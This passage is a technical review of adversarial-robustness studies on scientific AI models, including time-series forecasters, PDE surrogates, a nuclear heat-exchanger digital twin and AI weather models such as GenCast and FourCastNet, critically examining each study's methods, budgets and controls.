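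Errors in forecasts of electricity demand can have physical consequences. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers a grid operator who is reconnecting customers after a blackout and needs to know how much power each area will draw. A false forecast can lead to a restoration plan that the grid can't carry out. The attacker in this scenario changes a few external inputs, such as weather data, and knows nothing about the model's inner workings. Utilities increasingly run their forecasting models on cloud services, where an attacker may be able to submit inputs and study the outputs without entering the utility's own network.

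### Forecasting models for any kind of data

Unlike the models discussed so far, which each do one job, time-series foundation models learn from data in many fields and can then forecast a new series without further training. In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind the five-field study, attacked six of these models on eight datasets. Each model made its forecast from 128 past values. The attacks changed between a quarter and all of those values, starting from the most recent.

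PGD was used on the four models that allowed it, and SimBA on all six. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries one change at a time and keeps those that help the attack. The table shows how much the forecast error grew on two datasets, averaged over several budgets. A value of 1 means the error doubled.

| Model | PGD, electricity | PGD, solar | SimBA, electricity | SimBA, solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
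| TimesFM | 27.25 | 48.79 | 1.45 | 3.03 |
| Moirai | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| TimeMoE | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 1.43 |
| UniTS | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

On the same electricity data and with the same attack budgets, TimesFM's error grew to 28 times its original size, while UniTS's error grew by only 18%. So a model can forecast accurately without being nearly as sensitive as TimesFM.

TimeMoE's low PGD scores understate its vulnerability. SimBA, which doesn't use the gradient, did more harm to it than PGD on all eight datasets, and an attacker with full access to the model can run either attack. TimeMoE sends each input through only some of its internal networks, and this switching may disrupt the gradient that PGD relies on. UniTS did well against both attacks, which is better evidence of robustness, though a stronger attack might still succeed.

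Jiawen Zhang and colleagues allowed large perturbations, although they describe them as small. Each value could change by 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series. For a series scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the top of that range is a full standard deviation, nearly seven times the limit in the wind-power study. Even a forecast that just repeats the latest value would be off by a full standard deviation if an attacker changed that value by this much. (Variance is in squared units, so for an unscaled series the budget would depend on whether the data were in kilowatts or megawatts.) Their main results also include no random-noise control. For these reasons, the differences between models are more informative than the size of any one error.

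Giving the models 512 past values instead of 128 raised the error more than sevenfold when the attack could change half of them, although the longer history made ordinary forecasts more accurate. That fits the idea that more inputs give an attacker more ways to raise the error. Larger models were generally more vulnerable to PGD, but the version of TimesFM with 200 million parameters was more vulnerable than the one with 500 million, and size had no consistent effect under black-box attacks.

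### Attacks on the relations between inputs

Particle physicists have tried a different kind of attack, which keeps each input plausible on its own but breaks the relations between inputs. A detector records a particle collision as a list of numbers, such as energies, momenta and directions. Conservation laws relate these numbers, and physicists often understand the relations better than the distribution of any single quantity. Flek, Jung and colleagues (2025) designed their attack around these relations in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations*.

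The attack picks some of a collision's inputs at random and replaces each with a value drawn from that input's distribution across the whole dataset. It redraws the values until the model's answer changes, up to 100 times. After the attack has been applied to many collisions, a histogram of any single input looks almost the same as before, but the correlations between the shuffled inputs have shrunk towards zero. Checking the data one variable at a time would therefore reveal very little. The model 5x₁ − 4x₂ from the previous section has the same weakness, since it fails only when its two thermometers disagree, even though each reading is ordinary on its own.

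Flek and colleagues tested six models, all classifiers. Two sort particle collisions, one using 8 inputs and the other 87. The other four predict whether it will rain in Australia, recognise handwritten digits, recognise human movements and predict deaths in intensive care. For every model, shuffling more inputs changed more of its correct predictions.

These results are hard to compare with the others in this section. The changes to a single collision can be large, because a momentum can jump from one end of its range to the other. Flek and colleagues also assume that the correct label stays the same. But a shuffled collision may resemble the other class or be physically impossible, and they didn't run a simulation to check. Allowing 100 attempts also raises the success rate. If a single shuffle has a 5% chance of changing the answer, 100 independent shuffles have a 99.4% chance of changing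 it at least once. The attack can therefore have a high success rate even if the model handles most shuffled inputs well.

Flek and colleagues also added the shuffled examples, with their original labels, to the training data of models that had too little of it. This improved four of the six models with at least some settings, but mostly made the rain model and the smaller physics model worse. The attack stops when the predicted class changes, so a version for regression models would need a different stopping rule.

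### How general is the weakness?

The group behind the five-field study changed its conclusion in a later version, *Scientific AI systems require domain-aware robustness validation* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, July 2026). The abstract still reports that small, structured perturbations can destabilize predictions in all five fields. But it adds that the models fail differently across fields, and suggests that the vulnerabilities are "domain specific".

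That is more cautious than the 2024 claim, but testing one model per field can't show whether a failure is due to the field or the model. Other results suggest the model matters a great deal. TimesFM and UniTS forecast the same electricity series, but PGD increased one model's error about 150 times as much as the other's. Of the two wind-power models, only the one with thousands of inputs collapsed.

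The 2024 paper also describes failure under minimal perturbations as "completely unseen in classical methods". None of its five experiments attacked a classical method, so they provide no evidence for this. The earlier example of a linear model with 10,000 inputs is evidence against it, because linear regression is a classical method with the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues suggested, by analogy with the uncertainty principle of quantum physics, that the vulnerability is inherent in neural networks, but five chosen examples can't establish this.

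The experiments support the narrower claim that adversarial weakness isn't limited to images or to classifiers, and that good accuracy on ordinary data doesn't rule it out. The national wind-power forecast alone shows both. It is still unknown how common the weakness is among scientific models, because researchers chose these cases one at a time and used very different budgets. To find out, someone would have to test several models in each field using the method in the previous section.

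## How do learned substitutes for physical simulations fail?

Surrogates are useful for finding real adversarial failures because researchers can usually compute the correct output for a perturbed input. In 2022, Adesoji and Chen published what appears to be the first such test. They attacked Fourier neural operators for three standard problems: Burgers' equation, seepage through porous ground (Darcy flow), and the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern ordinary fluids. They ran PGD for ten steps from each of ten starting points, with maximum-norm budgets from 0.01 to 5, and averaged the squared error over 100 test inputs.

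The error grew with the budget in all three problems, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of the Navier–Stokes network. Its results section reports that the network's squared error rose more slowly than the budget, and that the network may be the most robust of the three. Its conclusion describes the same growth as roughly cubic.

They also concluded that the networks become more sensitive as the perturbation grows, but this doesn't follow from their other two curves, for Burgers and Darcy. They reported that the squared error in those cases grew roughly with the square of the perturbation size. A network with a constant sensitivity mismatch would show the same pattern, since doubling the perturbation doubles the error and quadruples its square. They ran no random-noise control, and they had only approximate reference solutions for Burgers and Darcy. Their study introduced a useful kind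 of test, but its results are weak evidence that these networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

### Attacks that use the solver

Sun attacked Fourier neural operators for the same three problems, but got better reference solutions by running the solver on every perturbed input. The table compares three attacks, each designed to maximize one of the three measures of damage. All the numbers are average recomputed-truth errors, which measure the real damage each attack did, in units that differ by problem.

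| Problem and budget | Prediction-change attack | Old-truth attack | Recomputed-truth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| Burgers, 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |
| Darcy, 100 cells switched | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.031 |
| Darcy, 875 cells switched | 0.029 | 0.031 | 0.077 |
| Navier–Stokes, 8 | 65 | 60 | 127 |
| Navier–Stokes, 64 | 191 | 89 | 325 |

On Burgers' equation, the first two attacks did no more damage with eight times the budget. They found inputs that changed the prediction, but the true solution changed along with it. A tester who used only these attacks might have called the network robust. The third attack did 5.6 times as much damage with the larger budget as with the smaller one, and it did the most damage on all 50 test inputs. For one Navier–Stokes input, it raised the error from 34.8 to 263.9.

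This comparison has no random-noise control, but the first two attacks partly serve as one. They had the same budgets and did much less harm, so the harm clearly depends on the direction of the perturbation.

For Burgers and Navier–Stokes, the most damaging perturbations had visibly finer ripples than the others. Sun's explanation is that the network and the solver respond similarly to the changes that affect the solution most, so they differ most on other changes, often rapidly oscillating ones. The training data probably contribute, because Sun made the Burgers inputs by smoothing random noise, which left the network few examples of how the equation changes fine ripples.

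The turbulence surrogate described earlier has a similar defect, because it preserved fine-grained disturbances that viscosity removes from a real flow.

### Blow-up, freezing and drift

U-Nets share this weakness with Fourier neural operators. A U-Net is a network from image processing that condenses a field to a coarse version and then restores the detail. In *Adversarial vulnerability of machine-learning surrogates for computational fluid dynamics* (2026), Jian-Nan Chen, Xiao-Yan Cao and Jun-Jie Zhang attacked both kinds of network on three two-dimensional flows. Both proved fragile, according to Dai and colleagues, whose summary of the study doesn't give error sizes. Chen and colleagues also point out that the usual training against attacks is impractical because every perturbed flow needs a new simulation.

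Dai and colleagues' own study of three-dimensional turbulence shows what happens when a surrogate takes its own predictions as input. They found three kinds of failure:

- **Blow-up.** The energy of the flow grows without settling. A U-Net multiplied it by about seven within roughly one turnover time.
- **Freezing.** The predicted flow stops changing, although real turbulence never does. A Fourier neural operator failed this way. Its energy stayed within the normal range, so a check on energy alone would have missed the fault.
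- **Drift.** The flow keeps moving and its energy looks normal, but other statistics go wrong. In one U-Net, a measure of how strongly the fluid rotates reached twenty times its proper value.

These failures occur without an attacker because the models amplify their own ordinary errors. One step of the solver multiplied the size of a perturbation shaped like the U-Net's own error by 0.94, while one step of the U-Net multiplied it by 1.06. If those factors stayed constant over one turnover time (20 steps), the solver would shrink the perturbation to 29% of its original size, and the U-Net would more than triple it.

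Across seven versions of their surrogate, Dai and colleagues found that how soon a model failed correlated with the strength of this kind of amplification, but not with the model's error after one step, which developers usually try to minimize.

### A heat exchanger with 102 inputs

The most detailed comparison of different networks concerns a heat exchanger of a type considered for advanced nuclear reactors. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (March 2026), Roy and colleagues study a digital twin, a computer model that uses readings from a real installation to estimate what is happening inside it. An attacker who can falsify some of the readings might make the estimate badly wrong.

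They trained four networks on 1,236 simulations and tested them on 310 others. The 102 inputs are the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. The outputs are the pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points. (Temperature is not among the evaluated outputs, although Roy and colleagues often discuss hotspots and thermal safety margins.)

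The networks differ mainly in how they combine the inputs:

- **S-DeepONet** processes the heat-flux values one at a time, from one end of the wall to the other, and updates a running summary.
- **POD-DeepONet** builds each output field by adding up 32 fixed patterns extracted from the training simulations. The network only chooses the weights.
- **NOMAD** processes all the heat-flux values at once and multiplies the result by a learned description of each position.
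- **MIMONet** joins the processed inputs and position into one long list and passes it through further layers.

The attack can change only a few inputs, but it can replace each with any value within one standard deviation of the training mean. An inlet temperature of 323 K could therefore become 275 K.

Roy and colleagues searched for the worst replacements with differential evolution, a black-box method. It starts with random candidates, each listing the inputs to change and their new values. It then makes new candidates by adding the difference between two existing ones to the best one so far. A new candidate replaces an old one if it does more damage, and the process repeats for up to 150 generations.

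An attack counted as a success if it changed the output by more than 30%. The table shows the percentage of test inputs for which attacks succeeded, next to each network's ordinary error.

| Network | Ordinary error | 1 input changed | 3 inputs | 10 inputs | 3 inputs, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 1.34% | 9.4 | 13.1 | 36.1 | 0.3 |
| NOMAD | 1.28% | 8.6 | 22.6 | 62.3 | 0.0 |
| S-DeepONet | 1.45% | 17.1 | 94.5 | 100 | 1.0 |
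| POD-DeepONet | 1.52% | 24.5 | 25.2 | 29.6 | 1.9 |

With three inputs changed, the attack succeeded on S-DeepONet in 94.5% of test cases, compared with 1.0% for random changes. The comparison favored the attack because it also chose which inputs to change. A random choice of one input picks a heat-flux value 98% of the time, and a single heat-flux value should matter less than the speed of the incoming fluid. The attack could also try up to 18,000 candidates for each test case, while the control used 50. A fairer control would apply random changes to the inputs the attack chose.

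### Measuring how concentrated the sensitivity is

To explain why the networks differ, Roy and colleagues introduced the effective perturbation dimension, which estimates how many inputs a network's output really depends on. It uses the Jacobian. Let sᵢ be the size of the Jacobian's column for input i, which measures how much the whole output field changes per unit change in that input. Then

d_eff = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)² / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

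d_eff ranges from 1, when only one input has any effect, to n, when all n inputs have equal effects. For example, if four inputs have sensitivities of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the sum is 6 and the sum of squares is 12, so d_eff is 6²/12 = 3.

Roy and colleagues prove that changing the single most sensitive input has at least 1/√d_eff of the effect of changing all of them, if the response is linear and the inputs affect the output in unrelated patterns. In the example, this lower bound is 58%, and the actual figure is 3/√12, or 87%.

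The measured d_eff was 1.02 for POD-DeepONet, 4.35 for S-DeepONet and about 32 for the other two models. POD-DeepONet therefore depends almost entirely on one input. Attacks on it succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and changing more inputs barely helped, even though its dependence on one input should make it vulnerable.

Roy and colleagues give two reasons. POD-DeepONet's average sensitivity is low, at 0.0003 per input, compared with 0.0008 for S-DeepONet and about 0.0022 for the others. Its output must also be a combination of 32 smooth patterns, which they say caps the error.

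Neither reason is convincing. An average over 102 inputs is bound to be low when 101 of them have almost no effect. A better measure of overall sensitivity is the square root of the sum of squared sensitivities, which appears in Roy and colleagues' own theorem. By the definition of d_eff, it equals 102 times the average sensitivity divided by √d_eff. It is about 0.030 for POD-DeepONet and 0.039 to 0.042 for the other three, so the networks are nearly equal. The fixed patterns restrict the shape of an error but not its size, because the network can give a pattern any weight.

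A simpler explanation is that POD-DeepONet hardly responds to any input but one. Its sensitivity to each heat-flux value is around 10⁻¹², which is effectively zero. Once the attacker has pushed that one input to its permitted limit, changing nine others has almost no further effect.

With this correction, d_eff predicts the success of single-input attacks quite well. If overall strength is about equal, these attacks should succeed more often on networks with a lower d_eff. The success rate is highest for POD-DeepONet (24.5%), followed by S-DeepONet (17.1%) and the two networks with a d_eff of about 32 (around 9%).

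But d_eff describes only the network, so a low value isn't necessarily a fault. If the real pressure and flow depended on one input alone, a perfect surrogate would have a d_eff of 1. Calculating d_eff from the sensitivity mismatch instead would show whether a few inputs account for most of that mismatch.

### How much of the change was an error?

Roy and colleagues measured how far each attack moved the network's output from its original prediction. They reported no new simulations for the perturbed inputs, so a perfect model could also have produced some of the changes they measured.

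The attacks on a single input have a serious problem because changing the input can also change the correct output. In three of the four networks, every successful single-input attack changed the inlet speed or temperature, as did 79% of those on the fourth, S-DeepONet. The attack could raise the inlet speed from 4.0 to 4.77 metres per second, or 19%. A real flow would speed up by about as much, and the pressure needed to drive it would rise by 19% to 42%.

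The predicted changes look much like the effect of a faster inflow. In the single-input attacks that passed the 30% threshold, the velocity component that carries the main flow changed by 15% to 17% on average in all four networks. The overall figure was higher because the pressure and one of the other velocity components changed more. The four networks have different designs, so their close agreement suggests that they were mostly responding correctly to the faster inflow.

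It would also explain why these attacks were so hard to detect. Roy and colleagues warn that every successful single-input attack passed a standard check, which flags outputs more than three standard deviations from normal. But the correct output for a slightly faster inflow is normal, so the check would not flag it. None of the three-input attacks on S-DeepONet, which were far more successful, passed this check.

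If the attack represents falsified readings, the change in the model's prediction is a reasonable estimate of the harm. But in that case, the single-input results show only that a digital twin needs a trustworthy reading of inlet speed, as a conventional solver would.

The attacks on S-DeepONet's heat-flux inputs are better evidence of a fault in the network. When attacks changed three inputs, about half of the successful ones altered only heat-flux values, mostly at the last few points of the wall. They changed the output by 43% on average. Raising three end values to the permitted maximum adds at most about 11% to the total heat, which seems far too little to change the whole flow that much.

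POD-DeepONet does not respond to heat flux at all, yet its ordinary error is almost the same as S-DeepONet's, so heat flux must have little influence on pressure and velocity in these simulations. S-DeepONet's strong response to heat flux is therefore probably spurious. The model's design explains the location of this response, because the values it processes last have the most influence on its running summary.

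The training data explain why nothing corrected this fault. Every heat-flux profile in the simulations has the same shape:

q(z) = q_max · sin(πz/H)

Here z is the position along a wall of length H, and only the peak value q_max varies. The 102 inputs therefore depend on only three independent numbers: inlet speed, inlet temperature and peak heat flux. The 100 flux values always rise and fall together, like the two thermometers in the earlier example, so a network can't learn from the data what any one of them does on its own. The flux near the ends of the wall is always close to zero, but the attack had to replace it with at least 6.3 kilowatts per square metre.

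Roy and colleagues say that the perturbed inputs stay within the convex hull of the training data, meaning that each is a weighted average of training inputs. That can't be true of a profile with a few altered points, because any weighted average of these sine curves is another sine curve. They also argue that a standard check on combinations of inputs would miss the attacks, but their calculation treats the 102 inputs as independent. A check that used the sine shape would detect a large spike. Detection would be harder in a real plant, where profiles are less regular, but a network trained on more varied profiles might also have learned to handle the spikes.

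The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain. Roy and colleagues describe errors rising from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%, but the two figures appear to use different scales. Pressures in the training data range from 98,450 to 102,380 pascals, so a change from the lowest to the highest is only 4%. The reported pressure changes of 51% to 73% make sense only if the outputs had first been rescaled to run from −1 to 1, whereas the ordinary errors were calculated in physical units.

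The ordinary error on the rescaled outputs must be much larger than 1.5%. Roy and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.012 to 0.014 on validation data, which can only refer to rescaled values. The square root of that is about 0.11, and rescaled values have a magnitude of at most about 1, so the typical error is at least 11% of the field. An attack that changes S-DeepONet's output by 43% is still serious, but that change is closer to four times the ordinary error than to thirty times.

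Roy and colleagues also present a theorem that accurate neural operators are inevitably vulnerable. It assumes that a network's outputs and derivatives both approach those of the true system, and shows that a perturbation can then change the network's output by nearly as much as it changes the true answer. But an accurate model should respond this way, and in the limit its error is zero when measured against the true answer recomputed for the perturbed input.

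New simulations of the perturbed inputs could settle most of these questions. Each of the original simulations took 45 to 90 minutes on a 16-core processor, so checking 50 attacks would take two or three days. *Beyond Uniform Sampling*, by three of the same researchers, uses solver answers for perturbed inputs, but for Burgers' equation instead of the heat exchanger. It also replaces the isolated spikes with smooth bumps about 20 grid points wide, which better represent a group of drifting sensors.

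### Architecture, accuracy and transfer

Ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of stability in both the turbulence and the heat-exchanger studies. The four heat-exchanger networks had nearly the same ordinary error, but changing three inputs pushed S-DeepONet past the 30% threshold almost every time and MIMONet only 13% of the time. Test data measure accuracy only on the kinds of variation they contain. These don't include a heat-flux value changing alone, so each design can respond differently to that change without losing accuracy on the test data.

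These studies don't show which architecture is safest. Sun's main results are for Fourier neural operators, which Roy and colleagues didn't test. POD-DeepONet looks stable against false heat-flux readings because it ignores them. In a design where heat flux strongly affected the flow, it would respond too little to real changes in heat flux, but would still score well on a test that measures how much its predictions change.

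The choice of attack also affects the ranking. Roy and colleagues ran PGD on 50 test inputs and compared it with differential evolution. With three inputs changed, PGD succeeded on S-DeepONet 6% of the time and differential evolution 94%. On NOMAD with ten inputs changed, PGD succeeded more often, 82% to 66%. PGD almost never succeeded on POD-DeepONet, even though trying high and low values of the one important input should have been enough. A low success rate may therefore result from a poor search rather than a robust network.

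Roy and colleagues suggest combining several different networks, because attacks designed for one rarely worked on another. The evidence that attacks rarely transfer is good only for those designed for S-DeepONet. When they reapplied the attacks that had succeeded on S-DeepONet, 83% worked on it again, but only 2% to 6% worked on the other networks. That fits the idea that S-DeepONet's response to the end of the heat-flux profile is specific to that network.

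The transfer results for the other three networks are hard to interpret. Only 9% to 13% of their attacks worked when reapplied to the same network, although all had supposedly succeeded there before. The percentages also suggest very small samples, of about 8 attacks for MIMONet, 11 for NOMAD and 17 for POD-DeepONet. If an attack works by falsifying the inlet speed, combining networks won't protect against it, because all of them should respond to the false speed.

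## Can small input changes steer an AI weather forecast?

Researchers have made AI weather models forecast storms that never came and miss real ones by slightly altering the starting weather state. But apparently none of them ran a physics-based model from the altered state, so nobody knows how much of each forecast change was an error. They also altered the state directly instead of the instrument readings used to produce it, which a saboteur might reach, and some of their changes were larger than they appear from the headline figures.

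### From instrument readings to a starting state

A forecast starts from an initial condition, an estimate of the present weather at every point of a global grid. No instrument measures this directly. Weather stations, buoys, balloons, ships and aircraft take readings at their own locations, and satellites, which supply about 90% of the data, scan the Earth in strips. Data assimilation combines these readings with the background, a short forecast made from the previous initial condition. It estimates the state that best fits both, giving more weight to whichever is usually more accurate.

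Suppose the background temperature at one place is 20 °C, with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer with an error variance of 4 reads 22 °C. The best estimate is the x that minimizes

(x − 20)² / 1 + (x − 22)² / 4

which is 20.4 °C. An attacker who raises the reading by 1 °C raises the estimate by only 0.2 °C. Other readings nearby dilute the effect further, and quality checks reject any reading that differs too much from the background or its neighbours. But assimilation also spreads an accepted reading to surrounding points and related variables, and the next background carries it forward in time.

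People do interfere with weather data. In April 2026, a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris recorded sudden jumps that coincided with profitable bets on the day's temperature. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a police complaint for tampering (Insurance Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026). Online forums suspected that someone had used a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer (Michigan Public, 2026). Anyone who did so would have wanted to change the recorded temperature, not a forecast, and one thermometer has very little influence on a global forecast. *Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious intrusion in 2014, when hackers temporarily disrupted satellite images from the US weather agency NOAA. An interruption like that is much easier to notice than a subtle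 change to the data.

### How the GenCast attack works

Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, attacked GenCast, a Google model that they describe as the leading AI forecasting system at the time. GenCast is a diffusion model, which means that it produces a forecast by gradually removing noise. It takes the current weather state and the one from 12 hours earlier, and fills the next state with random numbers. Over 40 steps, a network turns these numbers into a plausible weather map for 12 hours ahead. Each step computes

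zᵢ₊₁ = d(xₜ₋₁, xₜ, zᵢ, σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁)

where d is the network, xₜ₋₁ and xₜ are the two known states, zᵢ is the current estimate of the next state, and σᵢ and σᵢ₊₁ are the noise levels before and after the step. Like GraphCast, GenCast then uses its own output as input for the next step. Different random numbers lead to different forecasts, and a set of these, called an ensemble, shows the range of likely weather.

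An attacker needs the gradient of the final forecast with respect to the two starting states. A two-day forecast takes four rounds of 40 steps, and differentiating through all 160 would take far too much computation. Imgrund and colleagues replaced each round with two steps. They picked one noise level at random from each half of the range, and the network went from the higher level to the lower one, then straight to a finished map. They used this rough version of GenCast only to find the perturbation.

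A perturbation that works with one draw of the random numbers may fail with the next, so the attack draws new noise in each of its 50 iterations.

After each iteration, the attack adjusts the perturbation to keep it within the budget. For each weather variable, it subtracts the perturbation's average over the grid, so that it doesn't make the whole planet warmer or windier. It then shrinks the perturbation if its standard deviation over the grid exceeds a limit. Imgrund and colleagues based the limit on what one satellite might contribute. About 100 satellites feed the assimilation system of ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, so each accounts for roughly 1% of the observation error on average. To be cautious, they set the limit at 0.25% of the typical background error, which they estimated from GenCast's 12-hour forecasts.

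### What the attack did to the forecasts

Imgrund and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the world's 1,000 largest population centres and gave each a random date in 2022. They used weather data on a one-degree grid from ERA5, a global record of past weather produced by data assimilation. For each place, they altered the starting states two days ahead to try to produce forecasts of extreme wind, heat or rain. They measured the attack's effect as the median over an ensemble of five forecasts.

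A forecast counted as extreme if it departed from the normal weather for that place and date by more than a fixed threshold. This threshold was the 99th percentile of the largest yearly departures at each grid point, averaged over the globe.

| Forecast quantity | Noise needed for an extreme | Average increase at the 0.25% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C |
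| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm |

The attack increased the forecast wind speed by 111 kilometres per hour, which is itself close to hurricane force. Imgrund and colleagues report no random-noise control, but they tested two earlier attack methods for diffusion models with the same budgets. Neither reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain, so the direction of the perturbation clearly matters. The attack also depends on how GenCast is approximated. With one noise level instead of two, it kept only 59% of its effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain.

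They also tried to hide three real disasters by altering the states two and a half days before the peak:

- **Cyclone Amphan (2020).** The altered forecast showed no heavy rain in the target region around the Bay of Bengal. In the steps leading up to it, the storm rained itself out over the sea and weakened before landfall, which looked plausible.
- **The European heat wave of 2006.** The heat disappeared from the forecast, even outside the target region. The attack overshot, and GenCast predicted 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea.
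- **Hurricane Katrina (2005).** The attack lowered the predicted wind near New Orleans and raised it at another place on the coast. The forecast storm followed, and no longer struck New Orleans.

### What the percentages measure

The attack may change every one of the more than 5 million grid values in each of the two starting states. Imgrund and colleagues misleadingly describe it as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements. Their percentages compare the amount of added noise with the normal background error.

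Even then, the 0.25% limit could mean two quite different things. Suppose the background temperature has a typical error of 1 °C. If the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.25% of that, it is 0.0025 °C. But if the total noise grows by 0.25%, from 1 °C to 1.0025 °C, the added noise is much larger. Variances add, so its standard deviation is

√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07 °C

which is 28 times as much. The description of the method supports the smaller figure, since it defines the budget as the standard deviation of the perturbation.

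The detection test results fit the larger figure better, so the percentages probably describe growth in total noise. The test checks for an increase in the variance of the errors. With 10 million values, the measured variance fluctuates by about 0.045% by chance. Adding noise of 0.0025 °C would raise the variance by only 0.0006%, which is too little for such a test to detect. Yet the test detected 46% of the temperature attacks made with one of the two older methods, even though those attacks needed less than the 0.25% limit on average. A 0.25% growth in total noise would raise the variance by 0.5%, which is enough to detect.

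Either figure is an average over the whole globe, so the attack could leave most of the planet unchanged and concentrate its changes near the target. If it altered only 25 of the 65,160 grid points, an area about 500 kilometres across near the equator, the changes there could be 51 times the global figure. That would be 0.13 °C if the global figure is 0.0025 °C, but 3.6 °C if it is 0.07 °C. The attack could also alter wind, pressure and humidity in the same area by similar multiples of their usual errors. A real atmosphere would respond noticeably to changes that large, so judging whether GenCast responded wrongly depends heavily on how concentrated the perturbations were.

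### Would anyone notice?

The detection test assumed that the defender knew the normal error variance exactly. Imgrund and colleagues took the smallest perturbation that produced an extreme forecast and calculated how often a chi-square test, a standard test for excess variance, would flag it. The rates were 3.07% for wind, 2.96% for temperature and 0.20% for rain. Perturbations at the full 0.25% limit, which produced the near-hurricane winds, would be easier to detect. A real defender would know the error variance only roughly, and it changes from place to place and day to day.

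Imgrund and colleagues conclude that statistical detection isn't a viable defence, but they tested only one property of the data, pooled over the whole globe. A perturbation near one city barely changes the pooled result. If the attack concentrated its changes in 1% of the grid, the variance there would grow 100 times as much as the global variance. A variance estimate from a hundredth of the data fluctuates ten times as much, so a test on that region alone would be ten times as sensitive. A defender could test every region.

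Variance also contains no information about pattern. Winds and pressures in the atmosphere depend on each other, and Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't enforce these relations. They suggest that a check for physical inconsistencies might detect it. The low detection rates therefore show only that the attack can evade one simple but well-informed test.

### From a laboratory attack to a real one

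GenCast's weights are public, so an attacker could compute gradients, as Imgrund and colleagues did. If the model were secret, the attacker would have to learn from its published forecasts. A black-box attack that needs 1,000 attempts, which the researchers consider a low number, would take 500 days on a system that makes one forecast every 12 hours.

The attacker also has to know the starting states in advance to alter the readings in time. Imgrund and colleagues suggest computing the perturbation from an earlier forecast of those states. This might work, but the perturbation could lose some of its effect if that forecast is wrong.

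The largest gap between this attack and a real one is that it sets each grid value independently, whereas an attacker who controls one satellite can alter only that satellite's readings. Assimilation then combines those readings with data from other sources, which determines how they change the grid. The 0.25% limit keeps the total noise modest, but there may be no set of false readings that would produce the required pattern.

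Forecasts are also updated with each round of observations. An attacker who wants a city to stay unprepared for a hurricane has to keep the forecast wrong until it is too late to act, even as new readings arrive and the storm approaches. Imgrund and colleagues point out that assimilation might help the attacker, because each background forecast preserves some of the earlier tampering. The attacker could then spread smaller changes over several days, though the researchers didn't test this.

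These obstacles don't affect the scientific question of whether GenCast responds wrongly to the altered states. Running a physics-based model from those states would settle it, but Imgrund and colleagues don't appear to have done so. The heat wave is the best evidence of a real fault. It is hard to believe that small changes to the starting state could bring 5 °C weather to the North Sea coast in the middle of a summer heat wave, so much of that response is probably GenCast's own error. Amphan and Katrina are harder to judge because a real storm's course can depend on small differences in the surrounding winds.

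An experiment can't show that AI forecasts are easier to steer than conventional ones unless it also tests the physics-based model against its own worst perturbation. Many weather centres have the tools to find that perturbation. As Higgs (2026) explains, one common form of data assimilation already uses adjoints to compute gradients, much as AI researchers do for a neural network.

### Steering the forecast for a single place

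Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, tried to change the forecast at one location and leave it alone everywhere else. Their attack uses wavelets, which separate smooth, large-scale patterns from fine local variation. In the simplest case, a wavelet transform replaces two neighbouring values a and b with

(a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2

Changing only the difference between two values raises one and lowers the other, so their average stays the same. FABLE puts most of its changes into such differences, in both space and time, to preserve the broad weather pattern.

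One of the two models they attacked was a version of FourCastNet that they had retrained to forecast a single variable on a coarse grid of 2,048 points. For temperature, they tried to raise or lower the forecast at the target by 9 to 10 °C. On average, random noise changed the inputs 20 times as much as FABLE did, yet missed the intended forecast by 12 times as much.

The results for sunlight are the clearest evidence of a model error. The attacked variable in ERA5 is the solar energy that reaches the top of the atmosphere, which depends only on the Sun's position. Weather doesn't affect it, so the researchers could know the correct answer without a physics-based model. FABLE still pushed FourCastNet's forecast close to the false target. The forecast missed that target by a sixteenth as much as it did with random noise.

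The FABLE attack failed on rain in tests with a different model for North America. The resulting forecasts missed the target by about as much as those produced by adding random noise, and the best of the other attacks missed by only 9% less. Rain was the easiest variable to fake in GenCast, so how vulnerable a variable is in one model is a poor guide to how vulnerable it is in another.

The size of FABLE's perturbations near the target is also uncertain. The temperature inputs changed by only about 0.2 °C on average, but that average covers the whole globe, and the attack could change any single value by up to 2.5 standard deviations, or more than 50 °C. The same average could result from changes of about 40 °C at the nine grid points around the target and none elsewhere.

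### "Smaller than random noise"

Arif and colleagues used a method called WAAPO to attack a multi-variable version of FourCastNet, aiming to make a 24-hour forecast resemble the weather four days later. WAAPO alters only the initial condition, whereas the test in the five-field study altered the input at every step. WAAPO can restrict its changes to one variable or region, and it penalizes sharp edges and extreme values.

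The attack worked when it could alter surface temperature everywhere. When it could alter temperature only over South America, the forecast there changed but didn't match the target. Arif and colleagues suspect that the model mixes information between regions and dilutes a local change.

They report that both perturbations were smaller than random noise that hardly affects FourCastNet. This is true of their total size but not of their size per changed value, because the noise covered all 20 weather variables over the whole globe, while the attacks altered one variable, in one case over one continent. The table assumes a global standard deviation of 21 °C for surface temperature, as in Deng and colleagues' ERA5 data.

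| Perturbation | Total size, relative to noise | Share of inputs altered | Typical change to surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1 | 100% | 6 °C |
| WAAPO, temperature everywhere | 0.565 | 5% | 16 °C |
| WAAPO, temperature over South America | 0.105 | 0.3% | 12 °C |

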